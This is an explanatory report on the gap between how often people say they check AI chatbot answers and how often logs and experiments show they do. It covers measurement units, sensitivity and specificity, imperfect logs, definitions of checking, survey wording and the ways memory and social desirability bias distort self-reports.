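# The gap between self-reported and observed checking of AI answers

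## What the gap is and how it is measured

People who use AI chatbots often say that they check the answers, but a record of what they did can look quite different. The gap between self-reported and observed checking is the difference between what they say and what the record shows. In a hypothetical example, a woman tells a researcher, "I always check," but her browser history shows that she opened an outside source for one of the ten answers a chatbot gave her that week. Her statement and the history could differ for several reasons, and only one of them is that she misdescribed what she did.

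When a user says she always checks AI answers but her browser history shows fewer checks, she may be overstating. People like to look responsible when a researcher asks about their habits (social desirability bias). She may also mean something else by "check", such as reading the answer through to see if it makes sense or asking the chatbot whether it is sure. Her "always" may cover only the answers she thinks need checking. In *Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026), 68% of 153 frequent chatbot users said they always verify factual content, and 37% said the same of creative ideas. Or she may have checked somewhere the browser could not record, such as on her phone or with a colleague. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) covers seven ways of verifying an answer, including talking to a friend or relative and talking to an expert, neither of which would normally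 appear in a browser history.

In this report, checking means anything a person does to find out whether an AI answer is correct before using it. Researchers define checking differently, and the rates they report vary with the definition.

People need to check chatbot answers because chatbots write fluently whether or not the content is true, so a wrong answer reads much like a right one. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave people hard medical questions together with a chatbot's answers, half of them wrong. Participants who saw the answers with no indication of how uncertain the system was agreed with about 83% of the correct ones and about half of the wrong ones. They could open the links in the answers or search the web before deciding.

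### Four sources of evidence

Surveys record what people say they do, usually in general and from memory. Usage logs automatically record actions in a chatbot, search engine or browser, such as clicking a link or opening a tab. In a laboratory task, researchers choose the questions and answers, often with deliberate mistakes in the answers, and record what people do with them. Direct observation captures behaviour as it happens, using a human observer, a screen recording or an eye tracker.

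Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Fourteen said they always verified responses, 39 said they never did, and the other 947 fell somewhere between. That middle group could include both a person who checks one answer in fifty and a person who checks forty-nine. In Pyae's survey, by contrast, 67% agreed with the statement "Before I act on chatbot information, I double-check it." The two surveys asked different questions, and their samples also differed, since Pyae's respondents were mostly young and mostly students. Both studies relied on self-reports and recorded no behaviour.

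*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) reports a user study of observed behaviour, which measured how often participants hovered over or clicked on the references that chatbots attach to their answers. Both rates stayed below 25% on every system. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking.

The 74-point difference between the 96% of people who say they verify at least sometimes and the 22% hover rate means very little, because the two figures come from different people doing different tasks. They also use different units. The survey figure is a share of people, while the hover rate describes how often people used the references in front of them. If a thousand people each check one answer in ten, 100% of people check at least sometimes but only 10% of answers get checked, so the two figures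 can differ widely even when everyone reports accurately. Measuring the gap requires a self-report and a record of the same people doing the same tasks, counted in the same unit.

Experiments make it easier to compare reported checking with observed checking, since one experiment can contain a task, a log and survey questions. Villavicencio and colleagues logged every link click and web search, and after each question they asked participants which sources they had used. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions, with a chatbot that was wrong on about half of them, and used a browser extension to record the web pages people visited. They did not ask participants which sources they had used, because they considered the self-reports in earlier work noisy and worried that some participants would not disclose what they had consulted.

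Laboratory tasks are particularly useful because the researcher knows which answers are wrong and can see whether errors get through. They do not settle whether people checked, because a person can check and still miss an error. One participant in the medical experiment reported verifying carefully by web search and being very confident, but got 50% of the questions right, the score expected from guessing when each question has two options.

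### Three forms of the gap

In its simplest form, the gap is the share of answers that people say they checked minus the share that the record shows they checked. A positive number means that people report more checking than the record shows.

The gap can also be measured by the correlation across people, which shows whether those who report more checking also have more of it in their records. A correlation of 1 means that the reports rise in a perfect straight line with the records, and 0 means that the two have no linear relationship. Correlation does not show how much people overreport, since it would be 1 even if everyone reported exactly twice as much checking as they did.

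The third is agreement answer by answer, meaning whether the person's report of checking or not checking each answer matches the record. This requires a report for every answer, which Villavicencio and colleagues collected. A survey question about general habits doesn't provide that.

Researchers have compared self-reports with logs for much longer in studies of screen time than in studies of chatbots, and their results show how far the two can diverge. Screen time is different from checking, but it is similarly hard to recall because it is frequent, scattered and mixed up with other activities. Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021) pooled 66 correlations between reported and logged media use from 44 studies and found an average of 0.38. This is a modest relationship. Squaring it gives about 0.14, which means the reports account for roughly a seventh of the variation in the logs.

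The same meta-analysis was inconclusive about whether people over-report or under-report their amount of use. Reported use averaged 1.21 times logged use, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.94 to 1.54, so under-reporting is also possible. Of 49 comparisons of averages, 23 showed over-reporting, 23 showed under-reporting, and three had a reported average within 5% of the logged one.

The size of the gap depends on how it is measured. *Experience sampling self-reports of social media use have comparable predictive validity* compared adolescents' reports of their social media use with logs from their phones. The participants reported about 14 minutes of use per hour, while the logs showed about six. Reports and logs correlated at 0.44 across people, but at only 0.30 within the same person over time. The reports therefore distinguished heavy users from light users somewhat better than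 they distinguished a person's heavy hours from their light ones.

The two rates can even be identical while the reports are useless for individual answers. Here are ten invented answers from one person:

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported a check | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Record shows a check | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no |

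There are five reported checks and five recorded checks, so the difference is zero. But the report and the record agree on only four of the ten answers (3, 6, 7 and 10). This example is deliberately extreme. When the two rates match, reports that disagree with the record on more than half the answers are less accurate than random guessing at the same rate.

 In plainer words, the example is an extreme one, and real data look milder.

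Zhao, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity*, tracked teenagers' phones for three weeks. The logs averaged 4.89 hours of use a day, and the teenagers reported an average of 4.73 hours of total screen time. The averages were close, but the correlation between logged and reported use was 0.45. Averages can be close even when individual reports are wrong, because over-reports and under-reports cancel out. For social media, the researchers compared the logs with reports about the past year and found that 22% of the teenagers over-reported by at least half an hour a day and 31% under-reported by at least that much.

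### Sensitivity and specificity

Agreement answer by answer fits into a two-by-two table. Suppose that people received 100 answers and really checked 20 of them (these numbers are invented too):

| | Checked | Not checked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported as checked | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Not reported as checked | 4 | 56 | 60 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of real checks that a measure records. Here the reports include 16 of the 20 real checks, so their sensitivity is 80%. Specificity is the share of unchecked answers that a measure records as unchecked. The reports do this for 56 of 80, so their specificity is 70%.

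Two numbers are needed because a single figure for agreement can be high even when a measure never detects a check. In this table, self-reports match what was observed for 72 answers out of 100. A measure that recorded "not checked" every time would match for 80. *Measurement in Health and Disease*, a set of University of York course notes on medical tests, describes the same problem. If only five patients in 100 are ill, a test that comes out negative for everybody is right for 95. Cohen's kappa, a common index of agreement, does not fully solve this. In the York example, two very different tests have nearly the same kappa: one finds four of the five ill patients and raises five false alarms (0.54), and the other finds only two but raises no false alarms (0.56).

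The table also shows how fairly accurate reporting can produce a large gap. These people made 20 checks but report 40, of which only 16 took place. They forget few real checks and correctly describe most of the unchecked answers, but unchecked answers outnumber checked ones four to one, so there are many more chances for a false report than for a forgotten check.

Now keep sensitivity and specificity as they are and let people check 60 answers instead of 20. They report 48 of the 60 real checks and wrongly report 12 of the 40 unchecked answers, which makes 60, and the difference between the rates is gone. If they check 80 answers, they report 70 and appear to be modest. The size of the gap, and even its direction, depends on how much checking goes on as well as on how accurately people describe it. Two studies could therefore find opposite gaps among people who report equally well. (Someone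 who knows the sensitivity and specificity can work backwards from a reported rate to an estimate of the true one.)

### No perfect standard

So far, the table's columns have recorded whether people actually checked the AI's answers. A researcher who compares a survey with a log has only the log's record of checking, which has its own sensitivity and specificity.

*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes the same difficulty in medicine, where perfect reference tests are rare and researchers who assume that theirs is perfect attribute every disagreement to the other test. Assuming that a log of checking is perfect can likewise make honest people look dishonest. Suppose that people check 20 answers in 100 and report all 20 correctly, but do half of the checking on phones that the log does not cover. The log shows only ten checks, so people seem to report twice as much checking as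 they do. Although nobody misreported anything, the specificity of their reports drops from 100% to 89%, because they report only 80 of the 90 answers without a logged check as unchecked.

Something like this may have happened with the teenagers' phones. The logs recorded about half an hour of gaming a day, and the teenagers reported about two and a half hours. But they also said that only a third of their gaming was on smartphones, which is about 50 minutes a day. Gaming on other devices, which the logs didn't cover, could account for most of the difference, though probably not all of it.

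Logs can also err the other way. The extension that Yazan and colleagues used records which browser tab is active but not what happens inside it, so a page that someone opened and ignored looks the same as one that someone read closely. Participants could also delete addresses from the record. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* warns that ignoring such errors can make the measure being tested look worse or better than it is. It looks better when both measures are wrong about the same cases. For example, if a person forgets a quick glance at a source preview and the log has no entry for it either, the self-report and the log agree, but both are wrong.

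Parry and colleagues argue that logs, despite their faults, should still be more reliable than self-reports, though they accept that a mismatch shows only that one or both measures may have failed. *How the public checks information it thinks might be wrong*, a Reuters Institute survey report about online news, warns that people may overestimate how often and how thoroughly they check. It therefore seems reasonable to doubt the self-report first. But in the case of the woman with ten answers and one opened source, a researcher can easily test that doubt by asking her what she did with each of the other nine answers, then looking for traces of it outside the browser.

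## How the definition of checking changes the result

Asking people whether they checked a chatbot's answers only helps if the researcher has decided what counts as a check. Suppose a woman opened the source for one of ten answers. Asked about the other nine, she says that six looked right to her, that she asked the chatbot "are you sure?" about two, and that she never thought about the last one. She checked one answer if only opening a source counts, three if asking the chatbot also counts, and nine if deciding that an answer looks right counts too.

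### The acts that count as checking

The weakest form of checking that researchers count is judging from memory whether an answer is plausible. A user can also ask the chatbot whether it is sure, or put the question to a different AI system. She can open a link the chatbot cites, or go further and read the passage that should support the claim. The strongest form is comparing the claim with a source she found without the chatbot's help.

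Ways of checking an answer differ in how likely they are to reveal a mistake. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a paper about relying on AI arguments that users could not have produced themselves, counts a check as evidence only if it has a known probability of exposing a contradiction, whatever the chatbot replies. Opening a link without reading the page can reveal a dead or invented address and little else. Reading the passage can reveal that the source doesn't support the claim, but detecting an error in the source itself requires another source.

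The order is rough, and some ways of checking don't fit it. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) looks at Reddit posts by people who use AI for legal problems. In about 30 of the posts (19.6%), the poster had asked an AI system a question and then brought its answer to Reddit for feedback. This feedback comes from people rather than the AI, but its quality depends on what they know.

Checks also vary in how independent they are of the answer. In the interviews for *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026), people most often thought of Microsoft's Copilot as a search engine that summarised its results. Many verified its answers with the same search engines they believed it was using. If the search brings up the page that the chatbot summarised, the user can check whether the summary is accurate, but any error the chatbot repeated from the page will seem to be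 confirmed.

### One user and her 20 answers

Suppose a user receives 20 answers. She judges whether each one is plausible. She asks the chatbot to confirm five of them and opens a link for four others. For two of those four, she compares the claim with the source.

| What counts as checking | Answers checked | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any of these acts, including judging plausibility | 20 | 100% |
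| Asking the chatbot to confirm, or opening a link | 9 | 45% |
| Opening a link | 4 | 20% |
| Comparing the claim with the source | 2 | 10% |

All four rates correctly describe the same behaviour. A researcher who accepted only sources the user had found herself would get 0%, because the chatbot had picked the pages the user consulted in both comparisons.

Changing the unit being counted has just as large an effect. The rate is 100% under every definition in the table if the unit is "users who ever check", but it drops if the unit is single claims. If each answer contains five claims and she compared one claim in each of the two answers, she has checked two claims out of 100.

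The choice of denominator matters in real data too. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed 489,283 chatbot answers, each paired with the user's next message. They sorted these messages into accepting the answer, checking it (as in "What is your source?") and challenging it (disputing or correcting it). Checking and challenging together made up 28.7% of the 368,644 pairs in which the user was responding to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. Of all the pairs, they would make up about 22%. The analysis also left out answers to which the user never replied. If each of the 98,007 conversations ended with one such answer, including those would lower the figure to about 18%.

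None of these denominators is wrong. Leaving out a poem or a thank-you makes sense if the question is how people treat factual claims. But the 28.7% figure doesn't mean that people check more than a quarter of everything a chatbot writes. It also includes people who said the answer was wrong without asking for any evidence.

### Asking an AI whether the AI is right

Biswas and Lin could see users check an answer only when they questioned the chatbot itself. They counted a user who asked "Are you sure?" as checking the answer. If another user confirmed the answer in a textbook and moved on, they counted her as accepting it. A researcher who counts only independent checks would classify the first user as accepting the answer and the second as checking it.

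Commercial polls differ in how they treat such checks made by asking an AI. Clear Spark Digital's *Nearly 80% of Americans Make Decisions Based on AI* (2026), a marketing firm's press release about its survey of 2,127 American adults, lists asking the same AI tool follow-up questions as a way of verifying. In that survey, 41% of AI users said they did this, and another 15% said they asked a different AI tool. In F-Secure's *AI chatbots* (2026), a security software company's survey of 1,500 American and British consumers, only one user in five reported asking the same chatbot again. The wording may explain part of the difference, since a follow-up question that only asks for more detail could be counted as verification.

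F-Secure counts using AI to check AI answers in two opposite ways. Its question about how people check includes asking the chatbot again as one of the methods. Elsewhere, the same survey lists "Used AI to fact-check AI" as a risky behaviour, and 35.3% of users said they had done it.

F-Secure argues that checking an answer by asking the same model again is risky because the second query draws on the same training data and tends to fail in the same way. Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot gets 100 out of 1,000 answers wrong. When a user asks whether it is sure, it confirms all the correct answers and withdraws a quarter of the wrong ones. Of the 975 answers it confirms, 75 are wrong, which lowers the error rate from 10% to 7.7%. If she instead used an independent source that exposed 95 of the 100 errors, five of the remaining 905 answers would be wrong, or about 0.6%. In both cases,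 she could truthfully say that she had checked every answer.

Asking a different system probably falls in between. Some Reddit users in *Credible, Not Always Correct* compared answers from ChatGPT and Gemini, and one described making the models "argue with each other" to find errors and omissions. This can catch a mistake that only one system makes, but not one that both learned from the same material. In that case, their agreement may make the user overconfident.

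AI-delegated checks can still count as checking, because the user is trying to find out whether the answer is correct. But a rate that combines them with independent checks doesn't measure how much protection the checking gives, so researchers should report the two separately. Merck Manuals, a medical reference publisher whose survey appears below, can't separate them for one answer option because that option combined "other reputable AI" with search engines and websites.

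### What the surveys asked

Surveys from 2025 and 2026 have produced figures from 1.4% to 100%, and many of them seem to answer the same question. Two of the surveys are academic studies. *Understanding Student Use of Large Language Models Across Computer Science Subfields* (Nizamani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gave 211 American undergraduates a short survey after each of seven assignments. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) asked mostly open questions of 187 chatbot users, nearly all of them in Germany and Switzerland. The 90% figure comes from Merck Manuals' *More Than 3 in 5 Americans Use AI Tools for Medical Information* (2026), which reports a survey run by The Harris Poll.

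| Survey | Base | Question or topic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warren and colleagues | 1,000 US adults who use AI at least monthly | How often they take each of seven steps "to verify the accuracy of a response" | 1.4% always, 3.9% never |
| Nizamani and colleagues | Students who used AI on the assignment | Which methods they used: manual reasoning, testing, web search or none | 93–100% at least one method |
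| Ryser and colleagues | 187 chatbot users | Whether and how they verify answers | 38% always, 51% selectively, 11% never |
| Clear Spark Digital | AI users among 2,127 US adults | How often they verify | 17.4% always, about 12% rarely or never |
| F-Secure | AI users in the US and UK (between 1,045 and 1,165, depending on the question) | How often they check | 29.9% regularly, 34.6% only sometimes, 35.5% rarely or never |
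| Merck Manuals | 1,285 US adults who use AI for medical information | Whether they take steps to check its legitimacy | 90% do |

Three of these surveys report the share of people who say they "always" check, at 1.4%, 17.4% and 38%. The lowest figure may be partly due to Warren and colleagues asking separately about seven steps, including asking the AI for a confidence rating. Their results section gives totals but doesn't explain how the seven answers were combined. Hardly anybody could qualify if "always" means always taking all seven steps, but many more people could if it means always taking at least one.

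The 38% figure has a different weakness. Ryser and colleagues noticed that some participants who said they always verified also admitted relying uncritically on the chatbot's summaries. These participants may not have thought that summaries needed verifying, so they may have left summaries out when they answered "always".

Among the students, nearly everyone checked because nearly everything counted. Across all the assignments on which students used AI, 3.1% reported no verification and another 18.8% reported only manual reasoning, meaning that they thought the answer through. Without manual reasoning as a method, the overall rate would fall from about 97% to 78%. Web search alone ranged from 32.5% to 56% of users, depending on the assignment. (Testing deserves its place on the list, since running a program can expose an error that no amount of rereading would.)

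That study measures checking per student per assignment. A student who wrote eight prompts and tested a single piece of code could tick "testing", and there would be no record of whether they had checked the other seven answers. The 100% figure comes from an exercise on which only about 30 of the 211 students used AI.

Merck Manuals' 90% figure doesn't measure how often people check AI answers, since asking a doctor a single question is enough to count as taking steps. The figure also covers only the 62% of surveyed adults who used AI for medical information, so people who use it and take steps to check make up about 56% of the whole sample.

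Some headlines made the survey claims stronger. TechTarget's *90% of patients re-check AI chatbot health info with other sources*, a trade press report on the poll, described any checking step as a comparison with other sources, although one common step, chosen by 37% of users, was checking the sources within the AI's own response. Clear Spark Digital's headline similarly changed "always" in its own result to "consistently". The sponsors also have products to sell: Merck Manuals offers its own AI search tool, F-Secure sells protection against online threats, and Clear Spark Digital sells publicity. That doesn't make their numbers false, but it is a reason to check what the surveys asked before relying on the headlines.

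The differences in the table cannot all be attributed to wording, because the samples differ in country, age and AI use, and the surveys took place over more than a year. Contradictions within one survey are better evidence of wording's effect, because the people are the same. In F-Secure's survey, 70.1% of users said that they checked only sometimes, rarely or never. But when given a list of behaviours, only 30.9% ticked that they had relied on an answer without checking it at all. That leaves roughly four users in ten whose replies are hard to reconcile, unless they ignored every answer that they did not check.

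F-Secure also describes the same result in two ways. Its chart shows how often users check "AI chatbot answers", while its summary says that the same 35.5% rarely or never check responses "that sound confident". A person could easily answer differently if asked about confident-sounding responses rather than answers in general.

### What "often" and "regularly" mean

Survey researchers call words such as "sometimes", "often" and "regularly" vague quantifiers. They are easy to answer with, and hard to turn into numbers.

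Researchers can find out what words like "sometimes" and "often" mean to people by also asking for a number. Schneider and Stone asked 600 people to rate how frequently they had various experiences, on a scale from "never" to "always", and then to give a count for the same experiences. In *The role of response domain and scale label in the quantitative interpretation*, people said how many times in the past seven days each word referred to. The median was three or four for "sometimes", depending on the version of the question, and five or slightly more for "often".

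The neighbouring options on a scale can change how people interpret a word. In that study, some participants saw a scale that included "only occasionally", and others saw one with "occasionally" instead. For a question about happiness, the median for "sometimes" was three on the first scale and four on the second. For loneliness, it was three on both.

The survey researcher Tarek Al Baghal notes that answers on such a scale also partly reflect where respondents think they stand among similar people. *Examining the Meaning of Vague Quantifiers in Higher Education* cites a 2002 study by Wänke in which respondents who reported the same absolute amounts chose different words to describe them. A student who checks three answers out of 20 may say "often" if her friends never check anything, while a librarian with the same habit may say "rarely".

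When people say they "often" check a chatbot's answers, they may mean a count or a share. Someone who checks ten of 100 answers a week checks more answers than someone who checks four of five, but a smaller share of them (10% versus 80%). "Regularly" is even vaguer, since it could describe someone who checks one answer every Monday. When Warren and colleagues asked people to agree or disagree with "I often double-check AI responses for accuracy", the average was 3.41, a little above the middle of the scale. That average measures agreement with a vague statement, so it can't be converted into a rate of checking.

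*The choice of response alternatives in COVID-19 social science surveys* recommends against using vague quantifiers, such as "sometimes", to estimate numbers or compare them between groups. This seems right for checking rates, but Al Baghal notes that it is unclear whether most respondents can think in quantities. A person who has never counted her checks may answer "30%" with no better basis than she had for "sometimes". A more promising approach is to go through a short list of recent AI answers and ask what she did with each.

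### Why "when you check" cannot give a frequency

Some survey questions ask how people check AI answers, so the results don't measure how often they check. F-Secure reported that when people check, 76.8% search online and 53.5% rely on their own knowledge. Clear Spark Digital found that 72% of AI users use Google when they want to fact-check an answer.

Take one user who checks one answer in 100 and another who checks 90, both with a web search. Asked what they do when they decide to check, both will say "search online", and the result is 100%. To get the share of answers checked by web search, a researcher has to multiply two numbers:

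share of answers checked by web search = share of answers checked × share of those checks that use web search

A question about how people check AI answers when they do check doesn't measure how often they check. The polls don't quite measure the share of checks that use each method either, because they count everyone who ever uses it, and a person who ticks "search online" may do that for one check in ten. Multiplying F-Secure's 76.8% by the 29.9% who check regularly would therefore produce a number with no clear meaning.

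Conditional questions are still useful for learning which methods people use, but they need an option for people who don't check. When Warren and colleagues asked what motivates people to double-check, they included the option "I don't double-check AI-generated information".

### Can an expert check from memory?

A definition of checking that leaves out plausibility judgements may seem unfair to people who know their subject. A pharmacist who reads that a patient should start on 500 mg of labetalol, a blood pressure drug, twice a day can tell that the dose is too high without opening a link. She is comparing the answer with knowledge that didn't come from the AI system, so this is an independent check even though it takes a second and leaves no record.

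Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 American AI users a picture of a chatbot conversation. Each person saw one answer, either correct or incorrect, and rated its accuracy from 1 to 5. The wrong answers included advice to water a snake plant every day and to calculate acceleration by multiplying force by mass. Correct answers scored 3.78 on average and wrong ones 3.63. If the ratings are roughly normally distributed, a random rating of a correct answer would be higher than a random rating of a wrong one about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers didn't ask anyone to look anything up, so most of the ratings were probably plausibility judgements, which barely distinguished correct answers from wrong ones.

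The objection holds for the pharmacist but not for most people in the experiment, because she knows something that the answer could contradict and they do not. This can change from one question to the next, since an answer about tax law may sound fine to the same pharmacist even if she has no idea whether it is correct.

When a survey offers "own knowledge" or "manual reasoning" as a method, people who know the subject and people who rely on intuition can tick the same box. Ryser and colleagues count domain knowledge as verification, which is reasonable, but they also found that participants relied on intuition especially when they lacked such knowledge. They warn of an "illusion of validity", the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for unwarranted confidence in one's own quick judgements. Among the students who used AI, between 71% and 82% reported manual reasoning on each assignment, with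 no significant difference between assignments, while testing ranged from 27.5% to 87.8%. The students may have reasoned equally carefully about algorithms and web pages, or "manual reasoning" may describe what anyone does when reading an answer.

Some people decide whether to check an answer by first judging whether it is plausible. One of Ryser's participants said, "I only verify them if the answers seem wrong or unclear to me". In F-Secure's survey, 47.3% of users said that if a response sounds right, they don't question it further. A researcher who counts every plausibility judgement as a check would record these people as having checked answers they decided not to check.

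It would be better to ask people what they compared the answer with. A pharmacist could say they compared it with the usual starting dose of 100 mg, but someone who only found the answer convincing couldn't name anything.

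## How survey answers come to differ from behaviour

Survey researchers usually divide answering a question into four steps. The respondent works out what the question means, searches memory for relevant occasions, turns whatever comes to mind into an estimate, and decides what to reply. People can go wrong at any step, but errors in the first three are usually sincere, and people mostly try to look good when deciding what to reply.

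A hypothetical paralegal received 100 answers from a chatbot over the past month and compared 12 of them with an outside source. When a survey asks him "How often do you check AI answers?", he ticks "often", with little or no intent to deceive.

### Understanding the question

The paralegal first has to decide which answers the question is about. Reworded emails and dinner ideas don't seem relevant to him, so he thinks only of the 40 answers about law and facts. He made all 12 of his checks on those 40, which gives a rate of 30% instead of the 12% for all his answers. The 30% is correct for the question he believes he is answering.

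Researchers can prevent some of this by asking about one specific act, but then they miss other ways of checking. For *Examining Computer-Science Students’ Metacognitive Beliefs and Reported Practices in Verifying AI-Generated Code* (2026), Li, Tang and colleagues surveyed 294 students at one Chinese university and interviewed 11. In one survey question, students rated how much of the AI-generated code they had used in the previous month was code they had first understood line by line. The five options ran from "almost none" (1) to "almost all" (5), and the average was 2.88, just below "about half".

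In the interviews, students described checks that this question could not record. Several thought it was enough to know what each part of a program did, so they could check their code this way and still truthfully answer "almost none". Many also had an AI system check their code. One student generated code with GPT, then asked Claude Code whether it was right, and another accepted code only after it passed an AI review.

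Ten of the 11 students described delegating checks to an AI, in 30 interview passages. Only five described checks they had made themselves, in eight passages. These counts don't measure how common either kind is, because the interviewers didn't ask directly about either, and the researchers couldn't always tell whether a student was describing a routine or a standard they approved of. If the survey had offered "I asked an AI to review the code" as an option, it would probably have recorded more checking without any increase in independent checking.

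Two other questions in the survey had a simpler flaw. They asked how many times students had done programming exercises without AI, or had decided against using it because they expected errors, but the answer options were shares such as "about half". A student who remembered six occasions had to decide what total to compare them with.

### Recalling the checks

The paralegal remembers only ten of the 40 answers, and he checked five of those, a rate of 50%. Checking takes effort, which makes an answer easier to remember, and one check exposed an invented court case, which he is unlikely to forget. The answers he accepted without checking left him little to remember.

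People can also forget checks they made, since a glance at a source preview is as easy to forget as an answer accepted without checking. Whether people more often overreport or underreport their checking may depend on how the researcher asks.

If a question describes an event and asks whether it happened, people may say yes when it did not. Vraga and Tully (2020), in *Who Is Exposed to News?*, cite an experiment by Jerit and colleagues in which only some participants saw a particular news story. When the researchers asked about it later, 57% of those who had not seen the story said they had, and 33% of those who had seen it said they had not.

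If people remembered their checks that badly and checked 20 answers out of 100, they would report about 59 checks, of which 13 were real. Memory for checks is probably better than this, because a check is something a person does, while a news story can go unnoticed. But even a short delay doesn't guarantee accuracy. Vraga and Tully had people browse a simulated news site with eight video stories and asked them immediately afterwards which ones they had selected. Participants' accuracy still depended partly on whether the headlines contained political cues. Reports of checking could likewise be more accurate for some subjects, such as medicine, than for others, such as recipes.

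Open-ended survey questions undercount checks because people leave things out of their answers. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) analysed 527 written accounts by researchers who program. Each described one recent task and answered the question "How did you determine if the output of the generative AI tool was acceptable?" Of the 506 usable accounts, 52.8% mentioned running the code, 2.8% mentioned automated tests, and 2.0% mentioned a review by another person.

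O'Brien and colleagues treat these figures as lower bounds, since a scientist who wrote "I ran it" may also have compared the results with what she expected. They also counted only what an account stated explicitly, which lowered the figures further. For example, a scientist's report of looking at a plot drawn by the code counted as inspecting the plot but not as running the code, although the code had to run to produce the plot.

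They also warn that some scientists may have exaggerated, because the survey asked them to describe their own diligence. The two warnings are not fully consistent, because the counts are not strict lower bounds if some of the reported checks never took place.

When asked about their general programming habits, 28.7% of the same scientists said they regularly used unit tests, which are small automated checks on parts of a program. That is ten times the share of accounts that mentioned automated tests. Some people may have tested the code and not said so. Others may test their important programs but not a few lines that change the colours of a chart, and some may have overstated the habit. The survey data aren't enough to separate these explanations, though the second probably explains much of the difference, since many of the tasks were small.

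### Turning memories into an estimate

The question "How often do you check?" is about a habit, so the paralegal raises the five out of ten he remembers to 60%, because last month was unusually busy and he thinks of himself as a careful person. He believes this number, though he has no memory of more careful months that would justify the adjustment.

People who check some kinds of answer and not others find it especially hard to give a single estimate of how often they check. Li and colleagues interviewed a student who said he always understood all the logic of his competition code before submitting it, but did not look into how his front-end code (the part of a website that users see) worked. If a survey asks him how often he checks AI answers, his reply will depend on which kind of work he thinks of first.

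Studies of phone use show how poor people's estimates of their own behaviour can be, even when they have little reason to distort them. In *Likes and impulsivity*, Schulz van Endert and Mohr (2020) compared what 101 iPhone users reported with the usage data stored on their phones. The participants estimated their use in ranges, such as one and a half to two hours a day. Only 12% picked the range that contained the recorded figure, while 71% overestimated and 17% underestimated.

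Most of these overestimates were probably sincere rather than attempts to make a good impression. Few people want to seem more attached to their phones than they are, and the researchers had told participants at the start of the session that they would collect the phone data.

The reports still matched recorded use to some extent. The correlation was 0.49 for total screen time and 0.56 for "net" screen time, from which the researchers had removed music, television, calls and navigation. The phones stored only the last seven to ten days, whereas the question asked about average use, so some of the apparent errors may be differences between recent and average use.

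Phone research gives good reason to expect large errors in self-reported checking, but it doesn't settle whether people overestimate or underestimate how much they check. The 71% rate of overestimation may not apply to checking. In the meta-analysis by Parry and colleagues, under-reporting of media use was as common as over-reporting.

### Agreeing with statements about checking

Many surveys ask people whether they agree with a statement, such as "I double-check AI answers", instead of asking how often they check. This is easier to answer, but it allows for acquiescence, the tendency to agree with survey statements regardless of their content. Agreeing is often less work than thinking about the statement, so respondents may acquiesce even when they aren't trying to impress anyone.

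Li and colleagues could detect this because their survey included opposing statements, which students rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Three expressed a commitment to checking, such as refusing to submit code that the student could not explain. The other three gave reasons to do without checking or the skills it depends on. One of these was that it is acceptable to merge AI-written code (add it to the main project) without examining it line by line once it has passed all its tests.

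Agreement with the two sets was positively correlated, at 0.44, although students who agreed more with one set should have agreed less with the other. Of the 294 students, 50 (17%) agreed with both statements in at least one nearly contradictory pair. This tendency to agree was present even though the researchers had already removed 78 of the 372 questionnaires for careless or incomplete answers, including 61 in which the student gave the same number to every statement.

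To separate this tendency from the students' opinions, the researchers used a model that treats each rating roughly as a sum:

rating = usual level for that statement + student's tendency to agree + student's opinion + random error

The tendency to agree has the same effect on all six statements. For two statements from opposite sets, this means that

observed covariance = covariance due to opinions + variance of the tendency to agree

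Covariance measures how much two sets of ratings rise and fall together, and variance measures how much people differ. Differences in people's tendency to agree always raise the observed covariance, because the variance of that tendency is added to it and can't be negative. Li and colleagues estimated this variance at 0.65. If the students' opinions alone would have produced a covariance of −0.30 (an invented figure), the covariance of their ratings would be +0.35, and two opposed opinions would seem to go together.

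The correlation between the two sets changed from 0.44 to −0.34 once the model accounted for the tendency to agree. This model also fitted the data better than one that didn't.

The correction changed which beliefs predicted how well students said they understood their code. Before it, students who expressed more commitment to checking also reported understanding more of their code line by line, with a standardised coefficient of 0.38 after allowing for their other beliefs. After it, the coefficient was −0.20, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The belief that checking was unnecessary still predicted lower reported understanding, and its coefficient went from −0.41 to −0.68. Researchers may therefore learn more by asking people whether they think they can skip checks than by asking whether they believe in checking.

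These coefficients compare one kind of self-report with another, since the researchers had no record of what the students did. The model may also have removed some real opinions along with the acquiescence. A student who knows what each part of her program does can refuse to submit code she can't explain and still be happy to merge tested code without reading every line. She can agree with both statements without contradicting herself, but the model counts anything that raises her agreement with both as a general tendency to agree.

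Researchers can't make this correction without opposed statements. Some of the people who told Pyae that they double-check chatbot information may have agreed out of habit, but researchers can't estimate how many from a single positively worded statement.

### Editing the answer

By now the paralegal believes that he checks about 60% of AI answers. The survey's options are "rarely", "sometimes", "often" and "always". "Sometimes" would fit his estimate, but he ticks "often" because the survey comes from his employer. This is social desirability bias, and it is the only point at which he knowingly chooses the more flattering answer. Even if he had ticked "sometimes", he would have been relying on an estimate five times his recorded rate.

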